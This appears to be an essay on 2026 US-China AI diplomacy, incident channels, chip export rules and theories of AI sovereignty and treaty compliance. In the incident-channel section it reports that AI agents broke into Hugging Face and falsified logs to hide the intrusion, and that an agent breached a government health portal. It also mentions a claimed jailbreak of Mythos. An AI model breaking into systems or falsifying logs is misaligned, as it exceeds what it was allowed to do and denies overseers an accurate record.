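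This time the American and Chinese accounts nearly matched. The White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another exchange by November. The Chinese foreign ministry announced all three in similar terms, as quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China's account of the presidents' conversation adds that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

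The two governments differed over where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The disagreement does no harm while officials are only exchanging information, much as Sheehan recommends in "AI safety in parallel". If they wrote a common standard, presumably Beijing would want to take it to the UN and Washington would oppose that.

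The two governments also disagreed about what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the new body the China-US AI Dialogue. In November Trump said Xi liked his term, but Chinese accounts of their meeting that week still used "artificial intelligence".

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use the term more strictly. Taken literally, there would be nothing to report yet through a channel for "super intelligence incidents", while a channel for "AI incidents" could cover a chatbot's bad advice. Neither government seems to want either, so the threshold they set for a warning will matter far more than the name. In this dispute, the White House announced an agreement by China that China's own statements do not confirm,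 so commitments that both governments describe deserve more confidence than those described by only one.

| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue | Official talks on AI |
| Washington, September | "Super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel, under a name both leaders accepted | AI dialogue and incident channel, with joint prevention of misuse | The dialogue, the channel and another exchange by November |
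| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | More coordination on AI safety, and AI always under human control | Human control, with no common definition |

### What an incident channel requires

An incident channel is meant for cases such as an American company's AI agents breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers, or a Chinese company's agents breaking into an American hospital's. Officials are worried about similar cases. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how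 either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

A telephone number does not solve that problem, because the company has to notice the accident and tell its own government before Washington can warn Beijing. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would therefore first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The Hugging Face case shows that even this can be hard, because a company whose agents falsify the logs may not know what to report.

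Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries an October article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. In it, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggests that his state could act first because federal cooperation with China may be slow. California passed a law in 2025 requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. This partly addresses the American side of sharing warnings, although someone in Washington would still have to pass them on to China.

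The two governments then need a threshold for issuing warnings. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that they would probably focus on accidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system mistakenly attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Triolo's suggested trigger, an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access in either country, would produce many more warnings, including some about intrusions that did no damage. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Liu Chong's proposal for a common language of risk is partly meant to answer such questions.

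Yuyuan Tantian, citing people close to the Chinese negotiating team, lists the matters that the November round should settle:

- which situations count as a major risk, and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents a government must report, how soon, and with what information;
- what should happen if a government fails to report.

The last of these is the most ambitious, because a penalty for silence would make communication obligatory. It is also the item Washington is least likely to accept, given how Kratsios talks about dialogue. But the list is a good sign in one respect, since a government that wanted only publicity would not need to ask how many hours it had to make a call.

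Whoever answers must also be competent, and Triolo expects each side to need technical staff, perhaps in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would want word to reach both leaders quickly if an incident touched nuclear command systems. In mid-November, however, the two countries were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. A treasury secretary can reach a vice premier this way, but neither can interpret technical evidence such as log files.

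Finally, a warning contains secrets that somebody could misuse. It may describe how a company's agents work and which software flaw they exploited, and that flaw may still be unpatched in the sender's networks. Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

Some invented numbers show how these requirements fit together. Suppose that Chinese officials find American agents in a power company's network and think there is a 40% chance that it is a deliberate attack. If it was an accident, Washington would call 90% of the time. If it was an attack, Washington would make the same call as a cover story 30% of the time. After a call, the chance of an attack is

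$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 18\%.$$

If no call comes, the chance rises to about 82%, because silence now suggests guilt. A channel can therefore calm a crisis or make it worse, depending on whether someone calls.

If there is no duty to report at home and Washington hears about only half of the accidents, it would call after 45% of all accidents. A call would then lower the chance of an attack only to 31%, and silence would raise it only to 46%, so Beijing would learn little either way. If Washington would call just as readily to cover up an attack as to report an accident, a call would not change the chance at all. The warning therefore has to include details that the other side can check, but both governments want to protect such details.

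### Chips and the road to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences on AI. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to show that two nations could compete while meeting the responsibilities of leadership.

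On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips from renting time on them in data centres abroad. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The administration had already been trying to close such loopholes.

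Beijing invoked its sovereignty doctrine in protesting the rule. The foreign ministry called the rule a classic case of economic coercion. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests, according to a CNN report that HeadTopics reprints in Japanese as *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* (2026). The next day, Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump.

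The Chinese delegation let export controls dominate the AI talks in Geneva but, at least in public, did not do so in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention chip controls, Nvidia, rare earths or the trade truce. The threatened retaliation was in trade, where China's greatest leverage is its control of rare earths and other minerals. No Chinese official is on record as threatening to leave the AI dialogue.

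Both governments held firm on chips in the same weeks that they were exploring an arrangement on accidents. Washington tightened its chip rule days before the summit without offering to trade it for anything, yet its officials also proposed an alert system and an exchange of testing methods. Beijing threatened retaliation over the rule but kept the dialogue going. This reading is inferred from the two governments' public conduct, and Xi may have said something very different about chips in private.

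### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the Xinhua news agency, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and should make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI and drug control, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

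Trump claimed more, telling NBC News that he and Xi thought it would be good to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. The next day, at the White House, he said, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Unless one of the governments publishes a text, this is only a remark by Trump and not a safety commitment. The remark is still surprising, because in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead.

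Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second probably would not. Either would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and China's phrase about human control does not mention armies.

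The word "involved" would also need a definition, because an officer who has four seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

### The November round and the G20

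In September the two governments promised another exchange by November. China counts the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round, although some newspapers described the November one as the inaugural session. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked for a date on 8 October, the Chinese foreign ministry referred the question to the "competent authorities". By about 21 November, United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) had reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November and were preparing the round through the same channels as their trade consultations.

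The round confirmed for 27 November is better counted as scheduled than as held until one of the governments describes what its delegation discussed. The presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and either government could say that this fulfilled the September promise. But their conversation did not settle definitions, which the Chinese side had wanted the November round to do.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new Congress also takes office that month, and the Democrats who will control it want stricter limits on chip exports. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, called the G20 "the last chance" for foreign companies that want something from Beijing before conditions change. It could also be the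 last chance for a US-China text on AI. Such a text would more likely come from a meeting between the two presidents than from the G20 itself, because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern AI.

### Why the talks revived

Most accounts of the turn in 2026 begin with Mythos, and the timing fits. Sullivan said before the Beijing summit that the American attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". The alarm also explains the subject of the talks, since frightened governments might want a channel for accidents and a protocol against hackers after seeing a model that can break into banks. Later events renewed the fear. The agents' attack on Hugging Face came before the September agreement, and KJZZ connects Trump's remark about guardrails to technical outages in the United States that led him to replace his cyber director.

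The slow pace of the talks fits better with both leaders mainly wanting a calm relationship than with alarm. Two governments that were really frightened in May could have had a working line by November, especially since the proposal wasn't new. The leaders needed results to announce at each summit of 2026, and an AI dialogue was an easy one, alongside boards for trade and investment. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks China's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" because other American officials would restrict chips further.

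Alarm over Mythos seems to have put AI on the agenda. Trump and Xi had already agreed to a trade truce in October 2025, but the American side showed little interest in an AI dialogue until Mythos appeared. The wish for stable relations could not have started the AI talks by itself, though it seems to have kept AI on the agenda in a mild form.

Keeping chips out of the talks better explains how they survived than why they began. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended this separation in May, saying that separate meetings for such issues might create a better atmosphere. The dialogue survived the hard test of the 16 November chip rule, at least to the extent that officials still confirmed a date. The separation is limited, because Bessent and He lead the talks on both trade and AI. China also had less to complain about than in 2024, since Washington now licensed sales of Nvidia's H200,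 a good chip though not its best. Bessent says China has ordered few.

Chan offers another reason, that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. This fits Trump's remarks at his press conference on 20 November that America was first and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same article Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, describes the American aim as managing risks together while keeping the technological advantage. If Chan is right, Trump could become less willing to approve talks when a Chinese model catches up, which is also when both countries would have most reason to want them.

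### How far the relationship can go

Chris McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that this was because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which leaves neither country much reason to accept a common limit.

Nothing the two governments put in writing after Shenzhen contradicts him. The Chinese account repeated the September themes, and the American claims that went further were all spoken. Chan agrees that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

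McGuire's limit leaves room for much unfinished work. The presidents have already agreed to have a channel, so a channel with a definition, a deadline and trained staff would fall within the limit. It would also be more valuable than anything they announced in 2026. A written promise about military decisions would be a stronger test of his view, but it would disprove him only if it required one of the armies to change something and gave the other a way to find out whether it had.

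## Identity or interest as the source of stances

If McGuire is right that the US-China talks stay narrow because of each country's position in the race, the two governments would probably swap arguments after swapping places. Other scholars would expect less to change, because they think a state's idea of itself limits what it can concede, whether it is winning or losing. The difference matters to a negotiator because a government that wants to protect a market may accept compensation for losing it, while one that thinks its independence is at stake may be insulted by the same offer.

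### Two accounts and their predictions

The identity account comes from constructivism, a school of international relations whose best-known member is Alexander Wendt. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that states can't know what they want until they have an idea of who they are and how they stand towards others, and that they form these ideas by dealing with each other. He later observed that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do. The difference comes from the United States' relationship with each country. By the same reasoning, a country might run its hospitals on American software for years and start to worry only when it stops seeing the United States as a friend.

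Later constructivists added that states become attached to their roles. Jennifer Mitzen argued in 2006 that a state can come to rely on a rivalry for its sense of identity, and may then cling to the conflict even though it makes the country less safe. A government that sees its country as the natural winner of an AI race might reject a joint slowdown for that reason alone.

On the interest account, states invoke sovereignty to defend a lead or a market, or to resist dependence. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) apply Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty to AI and agree with him that states use the concept in their own interest, in many and often conflicting ways. They show that technology companies now use it too, selling "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. A government can therefore claim independence while buying these products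 from an American supplier.

Identity and interest can each explain any stance after the fact, because an analyst can find some self-image or interest behind every refusal. Comparing the two explanations is useful only if analysts first use each one to predict what should happen when a single factor changes.

| Change | Identity account | Interest account |
|---|---|---|
| A new government takes office, with the country's position in AI unchanged | The stance changes if the new leaders see the country differently | The stance stays much the same |
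| The same government is offered a different text | Wording and symbols decide, even if the duties are equal | The duties, and what they might lead to, decide |
| A shock makes dependence more worrying | Each state reacts according to its idea of itself and of the supplier | Each state reacts according to how much it depends and what it could gain |
| Someone offers money or access | It has little effect, or hardens the refusal | A large enough offer ends the refusal |

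### Four meanings of AI sovereignty

For the American government, sovereignty mostly means freedom from international bureaucracy, which was the theme of Kratsios's New Delhi speech.

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 combines a claim to non-interference with a demand for equal rights, which appeals to the developing countries China seeks to lead. The claim to non-interference is older than frontier AI. Yew and colleagues trace "internet sovereignty" to a Chinese government white paper of 2010, so Beijing did not invent the argument because it was behind in AI. The argument might still have served an interest in 2010, that of controlling what Chinese citizens could read.

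For the European Union, sovereignty means the right to regulate, which the Commission defended in its dispute with Washington over digital rules, and less dependence on foreign suppliers. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside. When the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

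India wants both autonomy in AI and access to it. The declaration it produced in New Delhi calls for cooperation that respects national sovereignty and for affordable AI. Earlier that year, the government had chosen 12 companies to build Indian models, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. These aims can conflict, because every hospital or bank that adopts a cheap foreign model makes the country more dependent on it. Other developing countries face the same problem. Chatham House describes an African initiative that builds models in African languages and charges for services in local currencies. Singapore and Rwanda have written an AI guide for small states, which Yew and colleagues interpret as pursuing sovereignty through coalitions rather than isolation.

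These differences would affect negotiations over, for example, a duty to test frontier models before release. The United States would probably ask whether an international body would run the tests, while China would probably ask whether anyone could use them to exclude Chinese models. The EU already has a similar requirement. India might care most about whether testing would make models more expensive or delay their arrival. All four could sign a clause about "respecting national sovereignty" because each would interpret it differently.

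The four meanings also fit each government's position fairly well. The leader wants freedom from common rules, the challenger wants equal rights, a rich buyer wants to regulate the seller, and a poorer one wants supply. This favours the interest account, but some cases don't fit it. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea governs and Japan claims, as disputed. This encouraged Korean efforts to build models that reflect Koreans' understanding of their history. South Korea lost no market or territory because of a chatbot's answer, so national identity seems the better explanation.

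The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call* argues that the American idea of digital sovereignty now closely mirrors the Chinese one, because the state asserts control in both. It cites an American executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks companies to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release. But Tanner and colleagues point out that the order was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. The comparison became much stronger ten days after the order, when the government made a company withdraw its best models.

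### A new president, a different text and a scare

The United States led in AI under both Biden and Trump, yet it went from proposing the first UN resolution on AI to voting against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. Its stance changed much more than its position in AI, as the identity account predicts when new leaders have a different idea of America's role.

But other parts of the American stance stayed the same after the election. Biden's negotiators kept direct duties for private companies out of the Council of Europe's treaty, and Trump's officials have objected to European rules for the same companies. Both administrations restricted sales of advanced chips to China. On this reading, identity explains the changing attitude to the UN, while interest explains the steady protection of companies and of the American lead in AI.

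An interest theorist could reply that the two presidents answer to different voters and donors, so the interests that mattered had changed. If so, those interests belong to a party rather than a country. Voters also choose parties partly by how they see the country, which makes it hard to separate explanations based on interest from those based on identity.

The United States refused the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi one, which had friendlier wording and dropped the support for UN institutions. The reversal doesn't show whether identity or interest explains the American stance, because a government could have opposed that support purely from interest.

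The scare over Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence, because the government stayed the same and only the danger changed. The scare moved Washington towards talks with China in May 2026. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) describes how, at home, the administration went within a few weeks from opposing any regulation of AI to reviewing new models voluntarily, and then to shutting down the most advanced ones. The administration's view of itself as an opponent of AI regulation did not prevent these changes. But it kept its language about global governance, which suggests that a state can change its conduct on safety more easily than its stated principles.

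### The suspension of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released days before. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier US use of export controls of this kind.

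An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

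The order conflicted with Washington's effort to get other countries to adopt American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the same administration, told Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the willingness to remove the best models so abruptly showed the export strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. The government had interests in both security and exports, and in this case it put its fear of a security breach ahead of its wish to sell.

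Foreign leaders reacted at once, many of them at a G7 summit in France the following week.

- France threatened to stop buying. President Macron said, "We won't buy any models made by these companies" if someone could switch them off overnight.
- Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports both this and Macron's remark.
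- India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. At home, people proposed a $5 billion fund for Indian AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.
- The European Commission wanted cooperation and independence together. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the problem a "shared challenge" and also a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

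The refusal was particularly awkward for Britain. Its AI safety institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but that work did not give the country a right to use the model.

All of these governments depended on American AI, and all talked more about sovereignty or access after they lost some of it, but the talk began before the cutoff. The Commission had presented its package nine days earlier, India had already chosen its 12 companies, and by Kerry's count about 46 governments were funding some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. In March, a YouGov poll had found that almost two thirds of Europeans favoured replacing American technology services with European ones (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*).

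Europe's dependence had also existed for years without causing this much alarm. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told Nolan that it was "something that we have always known, but never really felt". The interest account can explain the change if it counts the risk of a cutoff as well as the damage. As an invented example, say losing access would cost a country 100. If its officials think this has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is 1, and a home-grown alternative that costs 5 a year isn't worth having. If they then see a cutoff happen and raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss rises to 10 and the alternative is worth having, even though the country is no more dependent than before.

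Wendt's idea helps to explain where such estimates come from. An expert told Euronews (2026) that campaigning for digital independence grew in Denmark after American threats against Greenland. The threats changed how Danes saw the United States as a supplier, although they had nothing to do with software. The effect can last. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, recalls Angela Merkel's call for a "European internet". The distrust endured even though the Obama administration made large reforms.

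The differences between countries are harder to attribute to either identity or interest. Macron's defiance and Britain's request for an exemption fit their national traditions, since French governments have long prized independence from Washington and British ones their closeness to it. But interest predicts the same difference, because France has Mistral, the EU's most credible AI developer, which was raising money at the time, while Britain has no comparable independent company to promote. French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Their agreement makes party politics a poor explanation, but it is consistent with both identity and interest.

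The governments' next step looks more like interest. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica on 25 and 26 June, while the order was still in force. They had presumably planned this long before, but a government that saw the cutoff as an intolerable insult could have delayed joining for a week. CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* reports that Howard Lutnick had meanwhile offered "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. Governments therefore had something to gain by staying close to the United States.

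Governments that depend on a foreign supplier seem to talk about sovereignty mainly when that supplier starts to look unreliable, and they can still seek better terms with it while doing so. Such talk doesn't necessarily help safety. In Britain, for example, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat responded to the cutoff by criticising his country for putting safety rules ahead of competitive AI.

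### Offers that backfire

If a state's refusal came from identity, an offer like Lutnick's might make the state more stubborn. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from a conflict over land. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed residents of the West Bank and Gaza: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

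All the participants opposed the compromises, but some opposed them absolutely. Of the settlers, 46% said that it was never permissible to give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Ginges and colleagues call such a commitment a sacred value, and they call people who hold one moral absolutists. Of the students, 54% held sacred values about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees held one about the right of return.

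Each participant then judged a hypothetical peace deal in one of three versions, chosen at random. These are three of the six sets that Ginges and colleagues used:

| Group | Basic deal | With a material sweetener | With a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return |
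| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in a two-state deal | Israel also pays each family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return in a two-state deal | The US and EU also pay $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

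The symbolic concessions were meant to add no material benefit. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would take in no refugees either way, so the Palestinians would give up only their claim.

Participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with money, as economists would expect. Money made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent resistance, while the symbolic concessions reduced both reactions. With the concessions, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three quarters among the absolutist settlers, and the odds of intense anger roughly halved among the students. The concessions did not make people more confident that anyone would carry out the deal, so the participants seem to have valued the gesture itself.

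Scott Atran later wrote that offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, in a passage that The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes. That case is closer to AI because nuclear technology had no religious meaning to begin with. If people can come to treat enrichment as a national right, perhaps they could treat frontier models or chips the same way, especially if a rival keeps trying to take them away.

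There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to AI negotiations. Nobody has shown that any group regards AI as sacred, and governments have argued about frontier models for only a few years, while people have fought over the West Bank for generations. Unlike the participants, who might lose a home or a hope of return, AI negotiators are officials whose job is to weigh offers, although their voters may be less calm. Atran and Axelrod interviewed leaders as well as the public for *Reframing Sacred Values*, but those interviews were still about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The experiments also measured anger and support for violence rather than whether anyone would sign an agreement.

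Governments' conduct suggests that they treat most AI as something to trade. Washington licenses some chips to China and withholds others, and India joined Pax Silica in the same week it hosted a summit on AI for everyone. The findings are more likely to apply to a few symbolic matters, such as foreign inspectors in a national laboratory or a text that treats one country as a pupil of another. A sentence recognising each state's sovereignty is a small concession, so it would be sensible to offer one before money. The New Delhi declaration contained such a sentence, but it differed from the Paris text in too many other ways to show whether the sentence helped.

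### Surveys and national strategies

Public opinion could show whether stances follow national position. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly and independently in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international, so people's choices show how much each feature mattered.

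People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal focused on safety than one focused on innovation, which was the largest effect. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large and appeared in five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and American respondents had no clear preference.

In the survey, the publics of the two AI powers were the least keen on international rules, which fits the interest account. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where opinions also reflect a country's competitive position. But two countries are a small sample, and they differ from the others in many ways besides AI. The survey also found that people who favoured international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some sovereignty, were more likely to want international rules for AI, while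 left-right ideology made no difference. How people see their country's place in the world therefore matters, as well as its market share.

American public opinion can't explain the US government's firm stance, since Americans were neutral about international rules. Support for such rules was also strongest for AI in warfare, which governments most often exempt. Governments keep military AI out of treaties to protect their sovereignty, which seems to concern officials more than the public.

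Studies of national AI strategies give evidence for both interest and identity as sources of stances. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) codes 74 strategies and finds that 61 aim to build national capacity and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Since 59 countries can't all lead, many of these aims don't follow from a realistic view of the country's position. They may express how governments like to see themselves, or may be what every strategy is expected to contain. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) finds that economic competitiveness is central to strategies everywhere, which fits the interest account. It also finds that objectives vary with traditions of government and that European strategies put much more weight on social welfare, both of which are consistent with the identity account.

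The figures depend heavily on how each study codes the strategies. One study finds national security among the goals of 15 of 74 strategies, about 20%, and the other finds it in 45%. A strategy is also a weak guide to behaviour. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, treats strategies as evidence of what institutions want and calls for further evidence of what they actually do.

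### Evidence that would separate the accounts

A change in who leads would be the clearest test. If interests drive stances, a lasting lead by a Chinese company should make Beijing talk less about equal rights to AI and make Washington more interested in common limits. If both kept their present arguments for years after swapping places, the identity explanation would look much stronger.

Europe offers an earlier test, now that access to the American models has returned. According to Nolan, the Commission's proposals would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts and leave the other 90% open to all suppliers. A government that values autonomy for its own sake should keep paying for it even when nobody is threatening to cut off its access. If spending shifts back to American suppliers as the loss of access in June becomes less of a concern, Europe's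 talk of autonomy was probably about price and reliability.

Records of private meetings would also help show whether a state's stance comes from identity or interest. Officials who argue about dignity and independence in private probably mean it, while those who discuss only what a concession is worth are using sovereignty as a bargaining position.

Researchers could also repeat the sacred-values experiment with diplomats and security officials. They would first ask whether each official could ever accept foreign inspectors in a national laboratory, however great the benefit. They would then offer inspection alone, inspection with better access to chips, or inspection with a public statement of equal standing. Without the first question, researchers could wrongly conclude that an offer had no effect. If half the officials said "never", and the offer of chips raised opposition by 10 points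 among them and lowered it by 10 among the rest, average opposition would not change.

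## Which strategies produce commitments that hold

Four measures help negotiating governments judge what another government will sign and whether it will keep its commitments, whatever the reasons for its position.

- Agreement is whether the talks produce a deal at all.
- Participation is who joins. For frontier AI, the number of members matters less than which states they are. A limit on training that 100 countries accepted without the United States and China would stop hardly any frontier model.
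- Depth is how far the deal makes states do something they would not otherwise have done.
- Compliance is whether the parties then do what they promised.

A deal can do well on three of these and still achieve nothing. The New Delhi declaration has 91 endorsers and no known violations, but it contains almost nothing that a government could violate. To hold, a commitment must therefore be deep enough to matter, and governments must keep it.

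### Why good compliance can mislead

In the early 1990s, scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states mostly keep their treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and more openness, and saw little use for sanctions.

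In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states comply well with treaties but think this is because states choose which ones to sign. They imagine a school-board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts. An orchestra that has lost 75% of its rehearsals makes no more mistakes than one that has lost none, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals now plays easier pieces.

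In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can gain by breaking a deal to cut them. If the deal cuts tariffs by only 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to keep both countries from cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

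Arms control fits this argument quite well. The SALT agreements of the 1970s lasted without much enforcement, but the interim agreement mostly froze missile launchers at existing numbers, and SALT II would have let total weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and Downs and colleagues report that it had the most compliance problems of any arms agreement. For example, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons.

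In trade, enforcement grew stronger as governments made deeper commitments. Governments used sanctions only once under the old GATT system, partly because the accused country could veto them. When they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. None of the AI texts has a similar mechanism. If Downs and colleagues are right, the existing AI promises may hold without enforcement because they require so little, but a common limit on training would need it.

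A treaty's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the treaty with the situation at signing or with the recent trend. For AI, the two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty caps training runs at twice the compute of today's largest run, and that the largest run would otherwise have grown fivefold each year. The cap allows growth from today's level, but it cuts compute relative to the trend by 60% after one year and 92% after two.

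### Breadth and depth

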